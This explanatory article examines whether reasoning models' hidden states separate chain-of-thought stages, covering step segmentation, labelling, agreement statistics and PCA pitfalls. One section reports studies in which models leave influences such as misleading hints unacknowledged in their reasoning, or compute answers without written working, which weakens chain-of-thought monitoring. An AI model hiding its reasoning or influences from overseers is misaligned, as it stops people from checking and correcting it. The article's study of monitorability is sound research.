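# Do the hidden states of reasoning models separate the stages of a chain of thought? How to test it, and what two-dimensional plots can and cannot show

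## Hidden states, reasoning stages and what it means to separate them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain of thought, or trace, is ordinary text in which the model may restate the problem, propose a way to solve it, do some arithmetic and check the result. As it writes, the model computes a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. If the developer has published the model's trained parameters, anyone with enough computing power can record those numbers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined whether the numbers differ between parts of a trace that do different jobs, so that, for example, planning occupies one region and checking another. The usual evidence is a scatter plot with one colour for each job. "Do the stages separate?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence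 for the next.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It first swaps each token for a vector, an ordered list of numbers that it looks up in a learned table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the two parts of a layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

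*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + *a*(ℓ) + *m*(ℓ)

where *h*(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, *a*(ℓ) is what attention adds and *m*(ℓ) is what the feed-forward network adds. The vector *h*(ℓ) at one token position is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token using those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

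Two features of this design matter for finding stages in hidden states. Attention draws on all the earlier text, so the hidden state at a full stop can carry information about the sentence it closes, or about the problem, as well as the full stop itself. Each layer also adds to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after any layer as the input vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An early layer's contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything downstream uses it.

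A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but a scatter plot has room for only two per point. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and the 70-billion-parameter version with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers. Larger models do not always have longer hidden states. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and only 2,880 numbers per hidden state, although its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 116.8 billion parameters. For the smaller Llama, one token produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, and a trace of a thousand tokens produces about 131 million.

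### A trace and its stages

In an invented example, a user asks a reasoning model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and travels 210 km at a steady 84 km/h. The model might write the following before giving its answer.

| Step | Text | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question gives a departure time, a distance and a speed, and asks for the arrival time. | Restating the problem |
| 2 | First find how long the journey takes, then add that to 9:40. | Planning |
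| 3 | 210 / 84 = 2.4 hours, or 2 hours 24 minutes, so the arrival time is 12:04. | Calculation |
| 4 | Wait, let me check that. 84 × 2.4 = 201.6, which is less than 210. | Checking |
| 5 | 84 × 2.5 = 210, so the journey takes 2 hours 30 minutes, and 9:40 becomes 12:10. | Calculation |
| 6 | The train arrives at 12:10. | Stating the answer |

A step is a segment of the trace, here a sentence or two. A stage is the role a step plays in the solution. Steps 3 and 5, for example, belong to the same stage. The labels in the right-hand column are judgements, and a reader could dispute some of them, since step 4 also contains a multiplication and step 3 also arrives at an answer. Real traces are much longer and less tidy.

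### Why look past the text

The trace is appealing because it is already in plain language. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they acknowledge that this method misses some misbehaviour. However, a model need not write down everything it computes.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how far a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation. They gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and tried to predict each model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They compared a small classifier trained on the hidden states with a separate language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, an easier test that relies on recall, the classifier predicted the answer correctly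 far earlier than the text-only model. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, both started low and improved at similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the tests.

Another result from the same study is closer to a test of stages. The researchers had a language model mark the places where a trace backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation, much as in step 4 above. These places appeared almost only in traces where the classifier's estimate of the answer also shifted a lot. The results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the marked step itself. A "Wait" is therefore fair evidence about the trace as a whole, but weaker evidence about the computation at that point.

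Other work finds influences and computations that do not appear in the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint swayed a model, neither the reasoning text nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some models do better on simple synthetic tasks when the same filler text comes before the answer to every question.

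The text may also become a poorer guide as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, they found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models had been about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It reports that models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Mills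 (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI has also said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors.

Hidden states may contain information that the text leaves out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers copied hidden states from one run of a model into another and recovered the correct answer, even though the original trace had ended in a wrong one. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites work that predicted misaligned behaviour more reliably from hidden states than from the trace.

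Most of this evidence concerns answers, hints and misbehaviour. A further hope is that an observer could tell from the hidden states whether a model is planning, calculating or checking, and so find out whether a step that reads like a check differs internally from another calculation. This is awkward to test because the stage labels usually come from the text of the chain of thought, and the observer wanted to learn what that text might not show.

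### Four meanings of "the stages separate"

Someone who reports that the stages separate may be making any of these claims:

1. In a plot of two or three dimensions, the points for different stages look apart.
2. In the full space, the hidden states form clusters that a method can find without the labels, and the clusters match the stages.
3. A classifier that has learned from some labelled steps can recover the stage of steps it has not met before.
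4. The model's later behaviour depends on the difference.

A plot can show well-separated groups even when the full space contains no clusters. Suppose 60 points are drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a coin toss labels each point "planning" or "calculation". Some direction will give every "planning" point a score of +1 and every "calculation" point a score of −1, because finding one only requires solving 60 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. A plot with that direction as its horizontal axis shows two groups with a clear gap between them. In the full space, however, any two points are about √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 apart, give or take 1, whatever their labels. Methods that use the labels to choose the axes can produce this false separation when there are few points and many dimensions.

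Clusters can match the stages in one sample without helping to recognise a stage elsewhere. Suppose that all the planning steps in a study come from geometry problems and all the calculation steps from arithmetic problems, and that the hidden states cluster by subject. A clustering method that doesn't use the labels will find two groups that match the stages perfectly. A classifier trained on this sample will learn to tell geometry from arithmetic. On new traces, where each subject has equal numbers of planning and calculation steps, it will be right half the time, no better than chance.

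Conversely, a classifier can succeed where there are no visible clusters. Suppose the average planning state and the average calculation state differ by 4 units along a single direction, with the same round cloud as before around each average. A classifier that has found this direction and cuts halfway between the averages is right about 98% of the time. Yet two states from the same stage lie about 90.5 apart and two from different stages about 90.6, so a method that relies on distances between points can barely separate the stages. The four claims are therefore not ordered so that each one requires the one before it.

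The result also depends on the kind of classifier. Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the final answer from the hidden state at a single token, and ordinary linear classifiers did little better than chance, but classifiers that pooled the hidden states of many tokens succeeded at the same task. So one classifier's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

A classifier can decode information from hidden states that the model never uses, and readers often overlook this. In the train problem, the model can still attend to the word "Wait" in step 4 while it writes step 5, so the hidden states in step 5 may carry a component that encodes it. A classifier could then detect, with high accuracy, that a check has just taken place. But if no later computation draws on that component, a researcher can delete it and the model will still write that 84 × 2.5 = 210. Barez and colleagues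 give "leftover" information from earlier processing as an example of this kind of unused information. Baherwani and colleagues raise the same caution about their own result, in which a classifier recovered the correct answer from hidden states over the filler text. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that research on reasoning should study hidden states by default, but still treats results from classifiers alone as only suggestive.

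Showing that a model uses information in its hidden states requires changing those states and observing the effect. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a linear classifier to predict from hidden states whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. It then steered the model by pushing its hidden states along the direction associated with the decision, which flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The prediction alone would have supported only the third claim. The flips bear on the fourth, though a 79% flip rate is much stronger evidence than a 7% one.

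A plot on its own can provide evidence about only the first claim. It reduces each hidden state from several thousand numbers to two, so very different states can land on the same spot, and a gap in the plot can be small compared with the distances it leaves out. A nonlinear map can even create a gap where the full space has none. The plot includes only the examples used to make it, so it does not test whether a rule drawn from them would work on others. Drawing the plot changes nothing in the model, so it cannot show what the model's behaviour depends on.

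It is easy to infer too much from a plot. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near, to plot steps written by a small Llama model, and comments that the steps "naturally fall into functionally distinct groups". Closeness on the plot cannot establish that steps share a function, and the study examined function separately by reading the texts in each cluster. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) presented linear classifiers alongside their t-SNE plot and reported accuracy on test data. They used three variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" marker in the trace. The classifier for Step 1 was more than 99% accurate at every layer of all three. This supports the third claim, but the labels were step numbers. In the train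 problem, such a classifier would learn to tell step 3 from step 5, which are both calculation, so its success would not show whether the hidden states for calculation differ from those for checking.

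## Splitting a chain of thought, labelling the steps and choosing the activations

To plot reasoning stages, a researcher needs one vector and one label for each step. The researcher must therefore decide where each step begins and ends, which stage it belongs to, and which of its many hidden states will represent it. Any of these decisions can create or hide a separation between stages.

### Where a step begins and ends

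The easiest way to split a chain of thought is at blank lines. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this because reasoning models often leave a blank line between steps. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) splits traces from DeepSeek-R1, and from smaller models trained on its output, in the same way. Applying this rule takes no judgement, so anyone can reproduce the cuts. But blank lines are part of the layout and may not match the steps of the reasoning. A model may put a plan and its first calculation in one paragraph, or surround a single equation with blank lines and leave a fragment with no clear role.

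Sentences are a finer unit. In the train problem, step 4 would become "Wait, let me check that." and "84 × 2.4 = 201.6, which is less than 210." The second sentence does the checking, but on its own it looks like a calculation. A single sentence can also do several jobs. Step 3, for example, divides 210 by 84, converts the result to hours and minutes and gives an arrival time. Cutting it into clauses would separate those jobs but create more fragments that make sense only beside their neighbours. A unit's name does not always match its size, either. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, call their steps "sentence-level" but cut at line breaks, so a step can hold several sentences.

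A third option is to let the model number its own steps. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used a prompt that asks for step-by-step work and cut the output at markers such as "Step 1:". This often puts different kinds of reasoning in the same step. In the study's worked example, a question about a man who has taken a flight, Step 2 lists the three possible answers and also rejects one of them. The markers also number every step, which makes its position in the trace easy to identify.

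A way of splitting a trace that works for one question may not work for another. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a long trace goes wrong. They split traces at blank lines, then merged neighbouring blocks until each step had at least 400 tokens. Under that rule, the whole train trace would be a single step.

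In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) numbered every word of a solution and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to mark ranges of words and name the operation in each. A span then ends where the operation changes, which avoids most mixed steps. But GPT-5 chooses the boundaries and the labels together. If it draws the boundaries around the clearest examples of each operation, the operations will look more distinct than they are in the full trace. People checked the labels but not the boundaries.

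### Deciding which stage a step belongs to

Chen and colleagues label steps with a list of words. A step that begins with "Alternatively", or contains a phrase such as "another approach" or "another way", is a transition. A step that begins with "Wait", or contains "verify", "make sure", "hold on", "let me check" or a few similar phrases, is a reflection. Everything else is execution. The rule is fast and transparent, but it easily mislabels steps. "Put another way, the journey takes 144 minutes" counts as a transition. "Make sure to add the result to 9:40" counts as a reflection, though it is part of a plan. If step 4 of the train problem read "84 × 2.4 = 201.6, but the distance is 210", it would still be a check, but the rule would label it execution.

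A language model can label the steps instead. For their method RISE, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort steps into reflection, backtracking and others. Their prompt defines reflection as "checking its previous reasoning process and stating its own uncertainty", so a confident check may not qualify. GPT-5 also sees each step without the surrounding text, and step 5 alone doesn't show whether it is a first attempt or a correction. They instructed GPT-5 to answer "others" when it can't decide, so that class mixes doubtful cases with steps that are plainly neither reflection nor backtracking.

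Jeong and colleagues began with the four phases in George Pólya's 1945 book *How to Solve It*: understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back. They divided these into 28 operations and kept eight common ones for their main analysis:

- extraction, which repeats information from the problem;
- direct mapping, which turns a statement into a formula;
- decomposition, which breaks the problem into parts;
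- recall of a formula, definition or rule;
- deduction;
- algebraic manipulation;
- arithmetic computation;
- final answer.

This list includes no checking operations, so the eight-way results cannot show whether a check differs from an ordinary calculation. The only part of "looking back" on it is the statement of the final answer. Yet in the traces of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 marked 742 spans as one of four kinds of checking, compared with 285 as decomposition, which is on the list. Checks were rarer in the other two models.

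Episode schemes do include checks. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort steps into seven types: read, analyse, plan, implement, explore, verify and monitor. The types come from Episode Theory, which the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed to describe how people solve problems.

Here is one reasonable reading of the train trace under three of these schemes.

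| Step | Keyword list of Chen and colleagues | Eight operations of Jeong and colleagues | Seven episodes used by Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | Execution | Extraction | Read |
| 2. "First find how long…" | Execution | Decomposition | Plan |
| 3. 210 / 84 = 2.4 | Execution | Arithmetic computation | Implement |
| 4. "Wait, let me check that…" | Reflection | None (a check), or arithmetic computation | Verify |
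| 5. 84 × 2.5 = 210 | Execution | Arithmetic computation | Implement |
| 6. "The train arrives at 12:10." | Execution | Final answer | No good fit; perhaps implement |

The keyword list puts five of the six steps in one class, so a study that uses it cannot show whether planning and calculation separate. The eight operations distinguish those two but do not capture step 4. Only the episodes distinguish planning, calculation and checking, though step 6 does not clearly fit any of them. Two studies can therefore both report that "reasoning stages separate" after comparing different steps.

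Some researchers let a language model define the stages instead of choosing them beforehand. Matos and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 a random sample of 1,000 steps and asked it to invent labels, with definitions and examples. A second model, Google's Gemma 3, then assigned the labels. This method can find roles that a fixed scheme would miss. But they repeated the process for elementary, high-school and college mathematics and got a separate label set for each, so a difference between levels may come from the labels.

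*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* went further and named its stages only after clustering. An algorithm sorted the steps into five groups, and the researchers read the texts in each group and summarised what they had in common. People can find a theme in almost any set of sentences, so this procedure cannot show that a group isn't a real stage. Some of the names also seem inconsistent with the other results. For a small Llama model on questions about social situations, the group named "Answer Synthesis" comes third in the typical trace, before "Scenario Description", which comes fourth. A fairer test would have people label the steps without seeing the clusters, then compare their labels with the clusters.

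The remaining option, the step number that Sun and colleagues used, needs no judge and contains no labelling errors, but it records only position.

### How far labellers agree

Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, and more often when one label is much commoner than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate to expect from two labellers who use each label as often as these two do but assign them at random, then

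κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-5's labels on 84 spans. Three people labelled each span, from a pool of seven that included three of the researchers. GPT-5 matched the majority on 64 of the 84 spans, or 76.2%, and kappa was 0.715. The formula then gives *p*ₑ ≈ 0.165, so random labelling would have agreed about 16.5% of the time. This is slightly higher than the 12.5% for uniform guessing among eight labels because some labels were more common than others. Three spans had no majority, and the researchers counted them as failures for GPT-5. Without them, the match rate is 64 out of 81, or 79%.

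All three people chose the same label for 50 of the 84 spans, and two of them picked at random would have agreed on roughly 72% of the spans. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two labellers, was 0.666. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.715, which measures agreement with a majority vote that cancels some individual slips, so the two figures don't show that GPT-5 labels more reliably than a person. The disagreement between people does suggest that the categories themselves are blurred, since even people with degrees in engineering or mathematics disagreed on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

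Raw agreement is harder to interpret because it includes agreement by chance. Zhang and colleagues compared three language models and a keyword list as labellers for RISE, and every pair agreed on more than 85% of steps. With only three labels, that is not necessarily better than 76.2%. If two labellers each called 90% of steps "others" and gave each of the remaining two labels to 5%, at random, they would agree on 81.5% of steps, and an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.19. If the labels were evenly spread, the same 85% would give 0.78. Agreement with the keyword list is also weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the list contains the same words as the one from Chen and colleagues, including the misspelling "think differenly", and has the same weaknesses.

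### What labelling errors do to the result

If labelling errors are random, they make the stages look less separate than they are. A common measure of how well a classifier tells two groups apart is AUROC, the chance that it gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing scores 0.5. Suppose that a fraction ρ of each group carries the wrong label, regardless of the hidden state, and that a classifier would score *A* with perfect labels. Then

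measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2ρ)(*A* − 0.5)

With 10% of the labels wrong, a flawless classifier scores 0.90. The average states of the two groups also appear closer together than they really are, for example 3.2 units apart instead of 4.

Labelling errors are seldom random, and the results of the eight-operation study show how to check. If the 24% of spans on which GPT-5's label differed from the human majority's were random errors, spread evenly over the other seven labels, a perfect detector of any one operation against the rest would score about 0.86 on GPT-5's labels. Even if the true match rate were 85%, about the highest that a sample of 84 allows, the maximum score would be 0.91. Jeong and colleagues report an average of 0.937 for Qwen3-8B, which exceeds both limits, so GPT-5's departures from the majority must be partly predictable from the hidden states. The most likely reason is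 that many of these spans serve two functions, GPT-5 labels such cases consistently, and the classifier learns its labelling pattern.

Consistent errors like these raise the measured separation, and keyword labels are the extreme case. If every step labelled "reflection" contains a word from a short list, a classifier can score close to 1 by detecting those words and still miss every check phrased differently.

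### Which token stands for the step

A step of 40 tokens has 40 hidden states at every layer. Researchers usually represent the step by the hidden state at the delimiter before or after it, at its first, middle or last token, or by the average of all 40.

Chen and colleagues took the state at the blank line, which the model writes as a token of its own or as part of one, because it can sum up the thought and because it determines the first token of the next one. The second reason seriously complicates interpreting the plot. The score that the model gives a candidate next token *w* is, apart from some rescaling, the product *u*(*w*) · *h*, where *h* is the last layer's hidden state at the blank line and *u*(*w*) is a fixed vector for that token. If the model always writes the highest-scoring token, the states that precede "Wait" all lie in the region where "Wait" scores higher than every other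 token, and all the other states lie outside it.

If we colour those states with keyword labels, a step that starts with "Wait" counts as a reflection, so the coloured groups are largely "next word is Wait" and "next word is something else". These groups must differ by the last layer for the model to write different words, even if it has no internal notion of checking. The separation should also sharpen towards the later layers, as the model's next-word prediction becomes more definite. Chen and colleagues did see more separation in deep layers and attributed it to those layers holding more abstract concepts, but their plots are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the groups differ in their next word.

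This argument assumes that the blank line comes before the step whose label it carries. *SEAL* refers in effect to the blank line of each thought, which could mean the one before or the one after. In the train trace, the blank line between steps 3 and 4 would be labelled a calculation on one reading and a check on the other. If the blank line comes after the step, the next word is no longer the problem, but a classifier may be detecting the "Wait" that the model has already written.

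Results from Chen and colleagues give some evidence of how much the first word matters. They used their labelled states to build a steering vector, which reduces reflection and transition when added during generation. The vector raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 67.0% to 78.0%. A vector built from labels based only on whether a step began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" also gave 78.0%. On programming problems, accuracy was 18.5% without steering, 25.3% with the first-word labels and 28.5% with the full list.

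Another of their results is evidence against this objection. When they lowered the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", the model more often used other words to reflect and change course, while steering reduced the rephrased versions too. The vector therefore encodes more than those two words. It might still encode a wider family of openings, such as "Let me double-check", so the objection still applies to the plots. Reading the state several words into the step, after the opening word is fixed, is a simple way to weaken it.

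Jeong and colleagues used the activation at the middle token of each span for their main results, and repeated the analysis with the first token, the last token and the mean. They cut spans of more than 50 tokens to a 50-token window around the point where the model was least certain what to write next. In these spans, the "middle token" is the middle of the window, which is usually at or beside that point. They left out spans of more than 300 tokens.

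The mean generally gave the higher scores. For Llama-3-8B, average AUROC was 0.958 with the mean and 0.910 with the middle token. Averaging reduces the influence of any single token, but it also picks up cues from every word in the span, such as the many digits in a calculation. Step length also affects the mean. The average of 5 scattered states varies more than the average of 50, so short steps spread out and long ones cluster together even if nothing else distinguishes them. A study that reports only means should show that step length does not explain its results.

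### Which layer, and on what scale

Studies also choose different layers. Six of the eight operations in Jeong and colleagues' study were easiest to detect between layers 16 and 22 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues used the final layer for the main RISE plot, and *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* used it for its clusters. The final layer is the closest to the choice of the next word, so it is the worst layer for combining delimiter states with keyword labels.

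Trying every layer and reporting the best one overstates the result. With 36 layers and four ways to represent a step, there are 144 combinations, and the best one will owe part of its lead to luck. Subhnil and colleagues avoided this in their study of failure types by choosing layers with a different label. They picked layers 23 and 24 because a classifier there could best predict whether the final answer was right. Layer 23 scored 0.726 in the 4-billion-parameter model, with a confidence interval that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers, so the exact choice hardly mattered. But a layer that is good for predicting correctness may not be good for detecting stages. For stages, it is safer to choose the layer on one set of problems and report the result on another, or to average over a range of layers fixed in advance.

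Scale matters because language models often have a few dimensions with values far larger than the rest. Suppose that 4,095 dimensions of a hidden state vary with a standard deviation of 1 and one varies with a standard deviation of 100. That dimension accounts for about 71% of the average squared distance between two states. If it responds to punctuation, the plot will mostly show differences in punctuation.

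A large dimension that barely changes causes a different problem, which is that all stages look alike when compared by cosine similarity. If every state has the value 300 in one dimension and unrelated random values in the others, any two states have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 means they point the same way.

Jeong and colleagues first divide each hidden state by its length. This stops long vectors from dominating, but a large dimension still dominates within each vector. Subtracting the average state removes the effect of a large dimension that stays constant. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation stops a large dimension that varies from dominating, but it also gives dimensions that hardly vary as much weight as the others. No choice of scaling suits every purpose, so the plot is worth drawing with and without it. If the clusters vanish when two or three dimensions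 are removed, the claim should be about those dimensions.

### A step as a list of eigenvalues

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does not pick a token or take a mean. It summarises all the hidden states of a step with what it calls a spectral embedding. The states, cut down to 128 dimensions, form the rows of a matrix *X*, with one row per token. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix

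*G̃* = *X*ᵀ*X*

which has 128 rows and 128 columns. Its eigenvalues measure how much the tokens add up to along each of its main directions: the largest is the sum of the squared coordinates along the strongest direction, and so on down. The method adds the Gram matrix of each new step to the total for all the earlier steps, and represents the step by the 64 largest eigenvalues of that total.

Suppose a planning step has two tokens with two-dimensional states (3, 0) and (0, 1), and a checking step has two tokens with states (0, 3) and (1, 0). The planning step is strongest along the first axis and the checking step along the second. Each step's Gram matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the method gives both steps the same description. It discards the directions, which a linear classifier or a steering vector would use. It also discards the order of the tokens, because the Gram matrix is a sum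 over them.

Adding up the steps recovers a little of the information about direction. Planning followed by checking gives eigenvalues of 10 and 10, while planning twice gives 18 and 2. But it also makes the eigenvalues depend on the step's position, because they can never fall from one step to the next and their sum grows with every token. Later steps in a trace therefore have larger values than early ones whatever they are doing, and an algorithm that groups similar values will tend to group steps by how much text came before them. Consistent with this, one cluster for the Llama model had an average position of about 1.2 on each of three datasets, covering social situations, common sense and arithmetic, so it consisted almost entirely of first steps. The study treats the ordering of its clusters as support for their names, but the embedding would produce much the same ordering even if there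 were no stages.

### Reading from the wrong place

All these choices assume that the program reads the token the researcher intended. Subhnil and colleagues disclose in an appendix that theirs often did not. Software commonly processes traces of different lengths together by putting filler tokens in front of the shorter ones. If a trace of 300 tokens shares a batch with one of 500, it gets 200 fillers, and its 250th token moves to position 450. A program that still reads position 250 gets the 50th token. The researchers had stored the positions without allowing for the filler, so every reading was too early by the number of filler tokens, up to 512. For the final step, the reading fell inside the right step in only 51.0% of traces for the 4-billion-parameter model and 51.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. In the rest, it fell in an earlier step.

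A second, smaller error came from tokenising each step separately. A tokeniser may merge a full stop with the blank line after it when processing the whole trace but not when processing the step alone, and these differences add up. In a sample of 40 traces, the typical drift was 3 tokens. That hardly matters in a step of 400 tokens, but it is enough to miss a delimiter.

The error was not apparent from the headline numbers. The main classifier still scored 0.81 at predicting whether the final answer was right, because neighbouring hidden states in a trace are so similar. The researchers did not recompute their results with corrected positions. Studies of stages are more vulnerable to this error because their steps are often only a sentence or two long, so a shift of 50 tokens would attach the label "checking" to the calculation before it. Researchers can catch such a shift in a few minutes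 by converting the token at each recorded position back into text and printing it beside the step it is supposed to come from.

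## Linear projections: principal components and discriminant axes

Once every step has one hidden state and one label, the researcher must reduce the several thousand numbers in each hidden state to two in order to plot it. The simplest way is a linear projection, in which each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the same weights for every step. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the weights without using the labels, so it can hide a real difference between stages. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) chooses weights that separate the labeled stages as much as possible, which can make the plot show a difference that does not exist.

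### The axes of a PCA plot

Suppose there are *n* steps, with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. PCA begins by centring them, which means subtracting the average state from each to give *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The covariance matrix is then

*S* = (*x*₁*x*₁ᵀ + … + *x*ₙ*x*ₙᵀ) / *n*

and the variance of the steps along any direction *w* of length 1 is *w*ᵀ*Sw*. The direction with the largest variance satisfies

*Sw* = λ*w*

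so it is an eigenvector of *S*, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A PCA plot normally uses the first two as its axes, and its caption often gives the share of variance they explain, which is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

That share is also a statement about distance. Averaged over all pairs of steps, the squared distance between two states is twice the sum of the eigenvalues, so a plot that explains 20% of the variance keeps 20% of the average squared distance. For any single pair,

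(full distance)² = (distance in the plot)² + (distance in the discarded directions)²

so a PCA plot never lengthens a distance. If a gap of 5 units separates two groups in the plot, every state in one group is at least 5 units from every state in the other in the full space, though 5 units may be little beside the distances in the discarded directions.

Because variance depends on squared distances, a few extreme states can largely determine an axis. One state that lies 300 units from 999 others adds about 90 to the variance along its own direction. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports that in the middle layers of GPT-2 and an early Llama model, the hidden state at the first token of a text has a far larger norm than the rest. The post often leaves that token out. A reasoning trace comes after the user's question, so its steps normally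 exclude the first token anyway, but checking the states with the largest norms before fitting is still worthwhile.

### A stage difference that PCA hides

Suppose hidden states vary along three perpendicular directions. They vary with the problem's topic along the first and with position in the trace along the second, with a variance of 100 along each. Along the third, they vary with the stage, which is unrelated to topic or position. Half the steps are planning and centre on +3, and the other half are calculation and centre on −3, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each step. The variance along the third direction is therefore 3² + 1² = 10.

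PCA takes topic and position as its axes, which together explain 200/210, or 95%, of the variance. Planning and calculation steps have the same average and spread on these axes, so their colours mix completely on the plot. But a threshold at zero on the third direction misclassifies only about 0.13% of steps, those whose noise exceeds 3 standard deviations in the wrong direction. A PCA plot without visible stages is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states don't separate them, even when its axes explain nearly all the variance.

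Plotting more components helps. ICLR Blogposts drew all 15 pairs of the first six, and a grid like that would reveal the two groups in the example. But in a real model the stage direction might be the fiftieth component, or a mixture of many. Searching the pairs for the one that best separates the colours also uses the labels to choose the axes, so it needs the same safeguards as LDA. Rescaling doesn't reliably help. If we divide each of the three directions by its standard deviation, they all have a variance of 1, and chance variation in the sample determines which two PCA puts first.

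Position dominates some real plots. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) applied PCA to COCONUT and CODI, two systems that reason in vectors instead of written words. In COCONUT, the second component mainly reflected how far along its six-step chain a state was, and PCA could not separate chains that led to correct answers from chains that led to wrong ones. For written reasoning, *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete* (Gupta and Kumar) found no relation between the PCA directions and the directions that distinguish phases.

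### Variance and importance

Directions with little variance can matter to a model on new kinds of input, even when removing them changes little on familiar ones. In an early test of this, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets in nested sequences. They then simplified the vectors that attention compares, keeping only a few leading directions from a close relative of PCA. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

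Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to report two facts. The easy fact was the value of one input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned both perfectly, and they mattered equally in the layer just before the output, where each determined one answer. Yet the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*.

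A plot of the first two components from the 2024 experiment shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, with the values of the hard fact mixed together in both. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's answers on the easy fact were still all correct, but its answers on the hard fact were no better than guessing until they kept at least four. Pushing the hidden states along the direction for the hard fact flipped the network's answer for that fact alone, which shows that the network used a direction the plot left out. This took a smaller push than flipping the answer for the easy fact.

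This bias is hard to correct for because it depends on details of training. Teaching the network the hard fact first narrowed the gap, and adding more easy facts pushed the hard one into later components. Nor does the bias always favour what is easy. In one set of image experiments, shape accounted for more of the variance in a ResNet's representations than colour did, although the network learned colour faster.

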